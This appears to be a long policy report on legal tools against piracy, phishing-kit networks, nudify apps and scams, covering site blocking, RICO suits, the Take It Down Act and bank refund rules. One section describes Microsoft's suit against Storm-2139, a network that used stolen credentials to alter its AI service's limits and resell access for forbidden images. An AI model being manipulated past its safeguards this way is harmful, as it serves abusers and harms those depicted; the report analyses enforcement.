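If a site has no servers or domains within reach, a court can order local internet providers to block it. British courts began doing this after a lawsuit against an operator failed to stop the piracy. Film studios won a case in 2010 against Newzbin, a site that helped members find pirated films. The company behind it collapsed, and a near-identical site, Newzbin2, appeared with operators in the Seychelles. In 2011 the studios got an order requiring BT, the largest British internet provider, to block Newzbin2. BT already had a system for blocking images of child abuse, so it couldn't easily argue that blocking was impossible.

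The judge used section 97A of Britain's copyright law, which allows an injunction against a service provider that has "actual knowledge" that someone is using its service to infringe copyright. The provider doesn't have to be at fault and pays no damages. The provision came from a 2001 European directive that requires every EU member state to offer injunctions against intermediaries.

The EU's Court of Justice set limits on blocking orders in *UPC Telekabel* (2014), a case about Austrian access to the German streaming site kino.to. An order must not needlessly keep people from lawful material, and it must at least make the infringing material difficult to reach, though it doesn't have to stop everybody. In 2018, Britain's Supreme Court held in a trademark case brought by the jeweller Cartier that the rights holder should normally pay the internet provider's cost of carrying out the order.

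### One site or many

British courts blocked one famous site in 2012, 19 sites in late 2013 and 53 in November 2014, which let researchers compare the three rounds of blocking. Danaher, Smith and Telang used records of the sites that panels of British internet users visited. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, reasoning that a block should change heavy users' behaviour most.

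*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2015) found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services. Its users switched to other piracy sites or used VPNs to get around the block. But after courts blocked 19 sites in 2013, former users of those sites visited paid streaming services such as Netflix 12% more. The increase was 3.5% among the lightest users and 23.6% among the heaviest. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) found that the 53 blocks of 2014 cut visits to the blocked sites by 90% without increasing visits to other piracy sites.

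| Action | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal viewing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK, 2012: one site blocked | Users moved to other sites or VPNs | No increase |
| UK, 2013: 19 sites blocked | Fell | Paid streaming up 12% |
| UK, 2014: 53 sites blocked | Down 22% among affected users | Paid streaming up 6%; free legal services up 10% |
| Germany, 2011: kino.to shut down | Down 30% among its users for four weeks, then recovered | Up 2.5% |

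The likely reason is that blocking many sites makes piracy take more effort. Someone who loses one site can find another in a minute, but if the first 20 results don't work, Netflix starts to seem worth the money. The results are limited because visits aren't revenue, and heavy pirates might have been taking up Netflix faster than other people anyway. The research centre behind the studies also receives money from the film industry, but the same method found no gain from the 2012 block, a result the industry is unlikely to have wanted.

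*Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) examines the June 2011 shutdown of kino.to, Germany's most popular illegal streaming site. Police closed the site and arrested the people behind it, a much stronger measure than a block, but new sites soon replaced it. The market also became more fragmented, with no single dominant site left to target. *Baywatch* (Poort and colleagues, 2014) likewise found no lasting fall in illegal downloading after Dutch internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay.

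Police action against one operator and a block on one site therefore had much the same weakness, because both left substitutes available. The successful British orders covered more of those substitutes at once, although they were no better aimed at the people responsible. The software company also covered more substitutes when it complained about every seller's bank account.

### Lawful sites caught in the block

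Blocking can cut off websites that have nothing to do with piracy. An internet provider can block a domain name, which affects one site, or an IP address, which many sites may share. In August 2022, Austrian providers carried out a court order against 14 piracy sites by blocking 11 of Cloudflare's IP addresses. Thousands of unrelated websites became unreachable in Austria for about two days, according to Cloudflare, which hadn't known about the order. The owners of those websites had no chance to object in advance.

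Courts can avoid most of this harm by forbidding blocks on shared IP addresses. Blocking only domain names is safer but easier to get around, since an operator can register a new one within minutes. That drawback is acceptable because blocking can work without being perfect.

### The American bills

Site blocking dropped off the American agenda after Congress shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act in January 2012, the same week as the Megaupload raid. It returned in January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act, as Van der Sar recounts in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. The DEFEND IP Act, described earlier, merges that bill with a draft by Senator Tillis and competes with Representative Issa's American Copyright Protection Act. Both bills would work without the foreign operator appearing in court, and would remove the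 Rule 65 problem by giving courts express power over internet providers that aren't working with the site.

The bills differ most over VPNs, which only Issa's covers. It would apply to VPN services with more than 100,000 American users. Van der Sar notes in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that the bill doesn't explain how a VPN should block access "from the United States". A VPN hides where its users are, so a service might have to block a site for everyone or start checking locations. Leaving VPNs out, as the DEFEND IP Act does, protects people who use them for privacy, but it also lets users get around blocks as some British users did in 2012. The 2013 and 2014 results suggest that blocks can work anyway, because most people won't bother with a VPN.

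How rights holders use the power would matter more. The British evidence suggests that blocking one famous site at a time would mostly move its visitors elsewhere. Blocking dozens together would do more, but a judge would have to examine each site, usually with nobody there to defend it. Neither bill would help the driver, because both deal only with copyright piracy.

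## What have lawsuits against phishing and AI-abuse networks achieved?

Since 2021, Google and Microsoft have sued foreign operators of botnets, phishing services and a scheme to resell stolen access to AI, without waiting for Congress to pass new laws. They had little hope of collecting damages from most of these defendants. They mainly wanted court orders to show to the registrars, web hosts and other companies that the operators depended on.

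The procedure is much the same each time. The company asks for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side if a warning would give the defendants time to do more harm. The order normally lasts 14 days at most, so the judge soon has to hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which can stay in force until the case ends. Google is based in California but filed the suits described here in New York, probably because private plaintiffs can get RICO injunctions there.

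### Glupteba, 2021

In December 2021, Google sued two men in Russia and 15 unnamed people over Glupteba, a botnet of about a million hijacked Windows computers. Google alleged that they stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines and ran online shops that sold access to stolen Google accounts, among other things. The claims included RICO, computer fraud and trademark infringement. The judge granted a restraining order and then, two weeks after the filing, a preliminary injunction. Hosting companies took down servers used to control the botnet.

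Glupteba's developers had programmed infected computers to search the public record of Bitcoin transactions if they lost their control server. The operators could post the address of a new server there, and no registrar or host can delete it.

Unlike most defendants of this kind, the two men hired an American lawyer. Judge Denise Cote concluded that they had come to court to make money out of Google rather than to defend themselves in good faith. They had offered to hand over the keys to the Bitcoin addresses if Google paid them $1 million each. In November 2022 she entered a default judgment and ordered the men and their lawyer to pay Google's legal costs.

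Google counted 78% fewer infected computers after it acted against the Glupteba botnet. But in December 2022 the security company Nozomi Networks reported a new campaign, which had started in June and used ten times as many hidden control servers as the 2021 campaign. More servers don't necessarily mean more victims, so both findings can be right. Still, the operators were rebuilding within six months of the injunction, five months before the default judgment.

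Google kept using the method. In 2023, the *Final Default Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ended a case against alleged malware distributors about two months after Google sued them. In 2025, the same court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* covered BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices.

### Lighthouse and Darcula, 2025

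On November 12, 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed people over the Lighthouse phishing kit, under RICO, trademark law and the main federal computer-fraud law. It alleged that the kit had more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organisations, and that it had harmed more than a million people in 120 countries. According to Krebs on Security, when a victim enters card details on the fake site, the thieves try to add the card to an Apple or Google mobile wallet on their own phone. The bank sends the victim a code to confirm this, and the fake site asks for the code.

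Independent researchers describe a division of labour like the one Google alleged, but not necessarily a single organisation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a supply chain in which data brokers, domain sellers and hosts supply the kit developers. These suppliers could be separate businesses, each tied to the developers but not to the other suppliers, and a court might then decline to treat them all as one organisation. Google alleged that the groups were connected by past and present business ties and a shared online community on YouTube and Telegram, and nobody came to court to dispute this.

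Google quickly obtained court orders against phishing scammers using Lighthouse. Lee (2025), in *Google Gets Injunction in SDNY RICO Suit Against Phishing Scammers Using Lighthouse*, reported that Google's lawyers told the judge at a November 25 hearing that they had served the restraining order on registrars and got 340 email addresses from them. Two servers and 2,100 of about 2,500 domains were already offline. The judge granted the preliminary injunction at the hearing.

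By then Google had been saying for more than a week that Lighthouse had shut down. CyberScoop reported that two other organisations tracking the group saw signs of at least a disruption. The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini* repeats Google's account that the restraining order had shut the service down within hours. But the operators told their customers that their cloud server had been blocked because of "malicious complaints", and Barracuda's *Long arm of the law finally starts to thwart smishing* (2025) notes that it isn't clear what caused the disruption. A hosting company might have acted on an ordinary abuse report. According to SecurityWeek, the operators also seemed to hope they could restore the server.

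Google's removal of 2,100 domains did only limited damage. It was equivalent to removing about 8% of the roughly 25,000 domains that the security company Silent Push had found online in any eight-day period for the Smishing Triad, the wider group that sells Lighthouse. Lighthouse was also built to cope with losing domains. heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel* reports that it continuously checked browser blacklists and told customers when to switch to a new address. Losing a server that every customer relied on would have disrupted Lighthouse far more.

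Ford Merrill, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, expected the operators to disappear for a while and come back, perhaps under another name. He saw more promise in a default judgment that Google might later use to put pressure on hosting companies. Two Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba, hosted more than half of the phishing sites, and Google could show them the judgment and threaten to add them to the case. The judgment alone wouldn't make the hosts liable. Google's trademark claim would probably be more useful against them than its RICO claim, because trademark law is stricter on suppliers.

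Google filed another suit in December 2025, over a rival kit called Darcula. The Norwegian security company mnemonic had already studied the operation and found hundreds of thousands of victims worldwide, and Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, had traced the software to a 24-year-old man in China. The company linked to him said that it only sold software for making websites. A kit seller would need that defence under RICO, but no court has tested it. There seems to be no public measurement that separates the effect of Google's suit from that of the earlier publicity.

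### Stolen access to Microsoft's AI, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service, Azure OpenAI, changed what the service could do, and resold access to others. The suit targeted a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which it divided into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users, who made forbidden content with them, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's claims included RICO violations, computer fraud and breaking through technical protections on copyrighted software.

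The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, people in the network's chat channels began guessing who had been identified. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to those lawyers to blame fellow members. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of criminal investigations.

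Microsoft had two advantages here that Google lacked against Lighthouse. Some of the suspects lived in countries whose police work closely with the United States. The network also couldn't sell access to Microsoft's models without getting into Microsoft's systems, so the company could cancel stolen credentials without a court order. But Microsoft described its success by citing reactions in the chat channels. Without a count of stolen accounts or images before and after the suit, it's hard to know how much abuse it prevented.

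### Outsider Enterprise, 2026

Google sued the people behind the Outsider kit on June 12, 2026, according to FindLaw. It once again listed 25 unnamed defendants, telling the court that it didn't know their real names. It brought claims under RICO and trademark law, alleging that several cybercrime groups with different roles supported the operation from China and shared infrastructure.

Outsider's customers paid $88 or more a week for the templates, a live dashboard, a tool that recorded what victims typed, and ways around extra login checks. They coordinated their campaigns on Telegram. The Washington Examiner reports that the developers released the current version in July 2025 and updated it at least 75 times before Google sued, partly to avoid fraud detection. That rate of more than one update a week suggests a business with permanent staff.

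The kit's nearly 300 templates already covered toll agencies, mobile carriers and brokerage firms. Customers could also import website code that Gemini or another AI platform had written, which, according to the complaint, let them copy "virtually any legitimate website in minutes". The kit itself still handled the live theft of card details and login codes.

At about the same time, the FBI worked with Google and the network company Lumen on Operation Ghost Hook. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reports that the authorities seized several domains of the group's main administrative servers, a Shopify storefront, thousands of domains registered through American companies, and roughly $100,000 from the group's payment wallets. The FBI also used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to get information about its customers. That information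 could prove more valuable than the domains because it might lead to the affiliates, who did most of the stealing.

On June 26, two weeks after the filing, a judge barred the operation from having its members use Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. The judge found that the enterprise had "threatened the security of the internet", according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. The part about Gemini probably changes little, because Google could already close the accounts of people who break its terms, and an affiliate in China with a new account is unlikely to worry about contempt of court. The order could matter more for other companies. If another AI provider knows about the order and keeps helping the operators, Google could argue that the provider is acting in concert with them, though a court might well treat it as an ordinary supplier.

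### Who counted the losses?

Google and the FBI announced their actions against Outsider together but gave very different loss figures. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* puts the losses "in the millions", while the FBI put them at $1.9 billion. Google's complaint gave no estimate of losses, as Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) points out.

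| Who counted | What they counted | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, in its announcement | People defrauded | Hundreds of thousands |
| Google, in its complaint | People defrauded | Over 100,000 |
| Google | Texts to Android users with links to Outsider sites, two weeks in May 2026 | 2.5 million |
| Google | Texts that Android users reported as spam in those two weeks | 55,000 |
| Google | Web addresses (URLs), mid-November 2025 to mid-April 2026 | 1.59 million |
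| FBI | Stolen cards, in 55 countries since July 2023 | About 3.87 million |
| FBI | Losses over the same period | $1.9 billion |
| Group-IB | Phishing pages, December 2025 to May 2026 | Over 100,000 |
| Tapetum Labs | Victims' IP addresses, on about 1,000 domains | 123,638 |

The complaint's figure for victims is reported in Atkins (2026), *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*. ThreatCluster's *Dismantling of The Outsider Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* reports the victim figure from Tapetum Labs, a security research group. In *FBI helps take down AI phishing ring*, Fox News attributes the two FBI figures to Brett Leatherman, who runs the bureau's cyber division.

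The FBI's total works out at about $490 a card. Under federal sentencing guidelines, judges count at least $500 for every stolen card number, whatever the thief spent. At that rate, 3.87 million cards come to $1.94 billion, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount. If so, the $1.9 billion reflects the number of cards exposed, not the money taken, since many cards would have expired, failed or been cancelled before anyone used them.

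Google's figure looks too low. If 200,000 people lost a total of $10 million, the average loss would be only $50, which is small for someone whose card has ended up in a thief's mobile wallet. Google may have counted only losses it could confirm, or a shorter period. The FBI also publishes totals based on victims' reports, and Baird Holm's *Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud* cites more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses above $893 million. These totals miss people who never complain, but they are based on losses that someone noticed.

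The number of texts is more reliable, but it's a minimum for Outsider as a whole because Google counted only messages to Android users. It doesn't show how many people clicked, and according to The Next Web, the complaint didn't include the number who handed over their details.

### After the takedown

The best measurement of what happened next comes from Group-IB, a cybersecurity company that identified Outsider's pages by file names unique to the kit. It had found more than 10,000 domains before the takedown, and it found over 700 new ones in the month after Google sued. Three weeks after the FBI's announcement, one of its researchers received a text imitating Singapore's transport authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* reported the findings in September, but its headline, though accurate, omits how far the activity fell.

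The size of the fall is unclear because Group-IB describes the 700 both as pages and as domains. It had found 100,000 pages in the six months to May, or almost 17,000 a month, so a fall to 700 pages would be a drop of about 96%. If it found the 10,000 domains over the same six months, or about 1,700 a month, a fall to 700 domains would be a drop of nearly 60%. If it found them over a longer period, the drop would be smaller. Outsider therefore shrank, probably by more than half, but its remaining customers could still launch new sites.

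The true fall could be smaller than these figures suggest, because a developer who changed the file names would hide new sites from Group-IB. The figures also cover only one kit, and affiliates can rent another, so they can't show whether there was less phishing overall. Group-IB has also tracked a kit called Phoenix. VPN Central's *Phoenix phishing platform fuels global smishing attacks* reports that its users have imitated more than 70 organisations on over 2,500 domains since January 2025. To tell whether the suits reduced fraud, researchers would need regular counts of scam texts or stolen cards across all the kits, ideally from banks and phone companies.

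Outsider's operator, whom Group-IB knows only as ChenLun, also deleted the Telegram channel used to sell the kit. Its main group had more than 5,000 subscribers, over 230 of whom had paid. Losing that audience hurts a business that has to advertise to strangers. But paying customers already had the software or a way to reach the seller, which may explain why new sites kept appearing.

Tycoon 2FA, a kit for breaking into email accounts, seems to have recovered in a similar way. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* describes a joint action by police in several countries and a civil suit by Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations. By mid-2025, the kit had accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. Infosecurity Magazine later reported that it was active again.

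### What the suits can do

The main advantage of these lawsuits is speed. Google got preliminary injunctions 13 days after suing over Lighthouse and 14 days after suing over Outsider, while extradition in the Megaupload case has taken more than 14 years. A registrar or host that receives an order also has less reason to fear a complaint from the customer it cuts off. When the operators move, Google can go back to the same court, which costs less than filing a new suit.

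The suits also produce evidence. Companies that receive an order may hand over email addresses and account records, and police can use what the plaintiff makes public. Merrill thought the Lighthouse suit could help federal prosecutors bring criminal charges. heise online suggests that after a judgment, Lighthouse's customers could also no longer claim they thought the service was legal.

Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos thinks the Outsider suit may help Google push for sanctions, which would discourage lawful companies from serving the people named in the suit. He was quoted in *Experts Say Google's Recent Scam Lawsuit May Have Limited Impact*, published by OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists. Naming people is more effective when their real names are known. Microsoft identified four members of Storm-2139, one of whom lived in Britain, where an American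 company can get help from the police. Google has only online handles for Outsider.

Wisniewski supports anything that makes fraud harder but doubts that the suit will have "a massive impact overall". Schneier also backs the suit but is not sure it will have any effect. Their caution fits the evidence from Glupteba and Outsider, where activity fell sharply but the operations, or what was left of them, carried on. Since the suits cost little compared with the harm, a fall that lasts a few months may still justify them.

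The $100,000 seized from the group's wallets was a small sum for both the operator and the victims. If all 230 of Outsider's paying customers were renting at $88 a week, the operator took in about $20,000 a week, or roughly $1 million a year, so the seizure equalled about five weeks' income. Divided among 100,000 victims, it would come to $1 each. The affiliates kept the stolen money, so even emptying all of the operator's accounts would recover very little of it.

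Damages wouldn't go to victims of the scams. Google is suing over harm to itself, such as the misuse of its logos and the cost of its investigations, and a driver who lost $400 to a fake toll site isn't a party. According to heise online, Google could claim assets seized in the Lighthouse case if the authorities couldn't return them to victims. Civil suits also can't send anyone to prison, except for contempt. The FBI's list of results from Operation Ghost Hook included seizures but no arrests.

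### When the AI provider is the plaintiff

Scammers in the Outsider network copied Google's brand, texted its users and, by Google's account, wrote code with its AI, Gemini. The Next Web's *Google sues Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini to build phishing sites* calls it an uncomfortable truth that the company selling the AI is suing the people who misused it. Google itself disclosed the use of Gemini in a public complaint, which included screenshots from the scammers' tutorial videos. In its announcement of the suit, Google called the network "AI-powered" but didn't mention Gemini.

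A defendant with a lawyer would ask for Google's records to find out how many Gemini accounts Outsider's customers used, when Google noticed, how long it took to close the accounts, and whether its safeguards refused any of the requests. The lawyer would also ask what share of the 9,000 fake websites contained code from Gemini rather than from the kit's own templates or another company's AI. Google may have good answers, but nobody has the right to ask for them in an undefended case, and the judge has to decide only whether the scammers broke the law.

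Gemini is also one of several Google products that appear in these cases. Lighthouse's customers used stolen cards to buy Google advertisements for fake shops, and loaded other people's cards into Google's and Apple's mobile wallets. Outsider's software backed up stolen data to Google Drive until Google found and blocked the accounts. Google was a victim of some of this, since it may never have been paid for the advertisements. But someone who lost money to a fake shop might reasonably want to know how its advertisement got through Google's checks, and can't learn that from Google's suit against the shop's suppliers.

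When Google is the defendant, it tries to limit what it has to disclose. Textbook publishers who accuse it of profiting from advertisements for counterfeit books asked for the copyright notices it had received from others. After *Cox v. Sony* narrowed contributory liability, Google dropped its safe-harbour defence, and the judge ruled that the publishers no longer needed the notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). Dropping the defence was an ordinary litigation choice, but it kept the publishers from seeing how Google had handled those complaints.

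There are still good reasons to want AI companies to bring these cases. Google can see patterns across millions of messages and accounts that no victim could, and it can pay for a suit that will never recover its costs. Its share of the blame may also be small, because requests for login-page code are common and an honest web designer may ask for much the same thing as a thief. Outsider's templates also worked without anyone opening Gemini.

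In its suit against Storm-2139, Microsoft told the court that it didn't know exactly how the network's members had obtained all the credentials they used. Some customers may have been careless with them, or Microsoft may have made them too easy to steal. The customers whose accounts the network used weren't parties to the suit, so they couldn't ask the court to find out.

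## What do duties on platforms and banks add?

A driver who lost $400 to a fake toll site gets nothing from Google's lawsuit against the people behind the phishing kit. Lawmakers can help victims more directly by imposing duties on the companies whose services the offenders used. A law may require a platform to remove harmful material once someone reports it, a company to prevent the harm in advance, or a bank to refund the victim. Lawmakers have applied these duties to scams and faked sexual images of real people, two harms that AI makes easier to cause.

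"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a nude image. Some now turn a single photo into a short explicit video, according to *AI nudifiers pivot to video* from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. A survey for UNICEF estimated that 1.2 million children across 11 countries had been targeted by such images, Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

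### Suing the person who made the image

Since 2022, American victims have had a federal right to sue anyone who shares an intimate image of them without their consent. They can claim either their actual losses or $150,000, plus legal costs, according to Justia's *2022 US Code* (2022). In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the plaintiff had sent a private video to a romantic partner, and another woman allegedly obtained it and posted it on Facebook. The plaintiff gave up any claim for actual losses and asked for the $150,000. A victim who chooses the fixed sum doesn't have to put a dollar value on humiliation, a harm RICO doesn't cover at all.

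The 2022 law doesn't mention AI, so it's unclear whether it covers fakes. The U.S. Congress's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would settle that by covering any computer-made intimate image that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one, even if a label says it's fake. Victims could sue people who knowingly made, shared or requested the image without consent. Someone who made it but never meant to share it would be liable only if they knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was likely to harm the victim. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could use a pseudonym and would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever was later.

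The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but it had stalled in the House as of November 17, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns, according to Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

Suing individuals should work better against people who make AI-generated nude images than against scammers, because the maker is often a classmate or former partner. In 2024, a juvenile court in southern Spain sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation for AI-generated nude images of girls at their school. But Fortune (2024) reported that the tool they had used was still online.

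A victim might also sue the app's operator under the DEFIANCE Act, since the app's software produces the image. The operator would argue that it didn't "knowingly" produce the image, because a customer chose the photo and no employee looked at it. The victim could answer that a company selling nude pictures of people who aren't its customers is at least reckless about whether those people consented. I'd be surprised if courts settled this quickly, and many operators would be hard to bring to court anyway.

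### Suing the companies behind the apps

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 nudify sites in August 2024 under California's unfair competition law. Chiu's office said the sites drew 200 million visitors in the first half of that year, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. Several of the owners were abroad, and GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes* places the targeted companies in Britain and Estonia. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* names ten defendants and includes placeholders for 50 more whose names the city doesn't know.

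One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some domain registrars and registries also voluntarily helped take sites down. Chiu told Mantzarlis that by February 2026 two defendants had settled, the city expected default judgments against at least three, and it was still trying to serve one. Eleven sites had closed, "at least in California", but any that blocked only Californians would still be available elsewhere and to Californians with a VPN.

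Two other suits targeted operators abroad. In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, to stop it advertising its CrushAI apps on Facebook and Instagram. In October, a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, one of the best-known apps of this kind, which a classmate had allegedly used on her photos. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands. Her lawyers, who believe that people in Belarus run it, were still trying to serve it in January 2026.

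It's hard to tell from traffic figures whether any of this reduced use of the apps.

| Period | What was counted | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Unique visitors to 34 services | Over 24 million |
| January to June 2024 | Visitors to the sites San Francisco sued | 200 million, or about 33 million a month |
| October 2025 | Visits to ten leading sites | Over 10 million, up 4% in six months |
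| October 2025 | Visits to ClothOff's main domain | 1.98 million, more than double its earlier monthly average |

The 2023 figure comes from Lakatos's *A Revealing Picture*, and the October 2025 figures come from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The two counts cover different sites and may measure visitors differently, so the apparent fall from 33 million a month to 10 million may not be real. Only the 4% rise is based on comparable counts, and it suggests that traffic had stopped falling, if it ever fell. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis describe the apps as a whole as "remarkably resilient" to legal action and moderation.

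The apps recruit affiliates much as the spam pharmacies did. A "partner" posts referral links and earns a share of what new customers spend. One service claims that its partners have made $2.6 million, but Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, couldn't verify the figure in its report *Don't Look at This Photograph*. Unlike affiliates of a phishing kit, who rob people themselves, these partners only bring in customers and may never have made or shared a fake image, so the DEFIANCE Act would do little about them.

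Like the pharmacies, the operators depend on payment companies to collect their money. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that ClothOff took payments through accounts on G2A, an online games marketplace, by disguising its sales as game downloads. G2A suspended the sellers when journalists asked about them. A rule against serving these apps would give payment companies a reason to look for such sellers before journalists ask.

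Nudify apps also need advertising. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, at least 9,156 of them after September 10, three months after Meta sued Joy Timeline. The suit targeted one advertiser, and many others were also buying ads there.

Minnesota has gone further and banned the technology itself. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in July 2026 to block the law. The technology writer Mike Masnick thinks the ban is so broad that it's clearly unconstitutional, though he has no sympathy for the apps or for xAI. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report on the blog Techdirt that xAI also faces suits from people whose images Grok altered, and has sued one of its users over such images.

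### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. It also gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for victims to request removal. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any known identical copies, according to an FTC (2026) announcement. The FTC enforces this duty and takes complaints about platforms that don't comply.

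The victim doesn't have to find the uploader, prove who made the image or go to court. The platform's duty begins when it receives the request, whatever its state of mind. The Act goes further than the copyright safe harbour because it requires removal, and it helps victims when Section 230 would usually block a suit against the platform.

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Apple, TikTok and Discord, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, a post by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law. It also wrote to 12 nudify sites, telling them to "immediately come into compliance", according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). I doubt that this part of the law can do much about nudify sites, because an app that gives an image to the customer who ordered it may no longer host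 it when the victim finds out. The copy she needs removed is on someone else's platform or in a group chat.

The criminal provisions have had clearer results. In April 2026, a 37-year-old man became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. NCOSE reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, so closing any one app would have done little to slow him down.

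In June, the government made its first domain seizures under the Act, taking CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the site, American investigators shared their evidence with France under a cybercrime treaty, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The arrest probably matters more than the domain seizures, because the owner could have replaced the domains.

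Before the Act passed, critics such as EFF objected that it invites false notices. A person requesting removal must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The Act doesn't require the platform to tell the uploader or consider a reply, and it has no specific penalty for a false request. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability, while one that wrongly leaves an image up risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000. A platform's cheapest policy is therefore to remove nearly everything reported, including lawful adult material, news photographs and satirical pictures of politicians. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

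A counter-notice like the one in copyright law would be dangerous for intimate images. An abusive former partner could swear that the victim had consented, and the platform would put the image back until she went to court. A penalty for knowingly false removal requests would discourage abuse without letting the uploader force the image back up. Platforms could also restore material that obviously isn't an intimate image, such as a news photo of someone fully dressed, without exposing anyone. A wrongful removal is easier to undo than a fake nude left up for a week, because the platform can restore the post but can't make people forget what they saw.

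### Making banks refund scam victims

A scam victim's money can be returned, but an intimate image can't be made private again once people have seen it. American law already requires refunds for some scams. If a thief uses a stolen credit card number, federal law caps the cardholder's liability at $50, so the driver who paid a fake toll may recover most of the $400. But a victim tricked into sending a bank transfer generally has no such protection, because the victim has usually authorised the payment.

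Britain closed much of that gap on October 7, 2024, when its Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund people tricked into transferring money to a scammer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. Firms normally have five business days to pay. They can keep the first £100, and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent or part of the fraud. Vulnerable customers get their money back even if they were grossly negligent.

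The sending bank pays the victim and recovers half from the bank that received the money. This split was the main change from the earlier voluntary scheme, under which sending banks bore nearly all the cost. Scammers usually collect the money through mule accounts, which they borrow or buy from other people or open under false names. The receiving bank is the one that can spot such an account, but it used to have little financial reason to look.

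Suppose scammers take £2 million in a year through mule accounts at one bank. The receiving bank now owes £1 million of the refunds. If better checks would halve the fraud, they would save it £500,000, so it should be willing to spend £300,000 on them. But it wouldn't spend £700,000, even though the checks would prevent £1 million of fraud, because half of the benefit goes to the sending banks. A 50:50 split gives both banks a reason to act, but a weaker one than either would have if it paid the whole loss.

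In the rule's first nine months, firms refunded victims about £112 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases that it covered. The effect on fraud is less clear. According to the trade body UK Finance, losses to this kind of scam fell by 2% in 2024, to £450.7 million, and the number of cases fell by 20%, but the rule was in force for less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, losses rose by 12% from a year earlier, to about £258 million, while the number of cases fell by 8%. Much of the rise came from investment scams, in which people often lose large sums.

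The number of cases fell, although opponents had predicted that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and attract fraudulent claims. But losses rose, so liability alone doesn't seem to have led banks to stop the fraud, at least in the first year. The 88% also doesn't describe all of these losses, since it leaves out payments abroad and others that the rule doesn't cover.

Britain's rule also places no duty on the platforms where many scams begin. About 70% of the cases that UK Finance counted in 2024 started online. A social network that sells an advertisement to a scammer keeps the fee, while the two banks pay for the victim's loss.

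### Duties to prevent scams

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, will require certain digital platforms, as well as banks and phone companies, to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Maximum fines will be about A$50 million or more. Refunds aren't automatic, so a victim has to show that a company broke its duties, through the company's complaints process, an ombudsman or a court. The loss can then be shared between, for instance, a bank and a social network.

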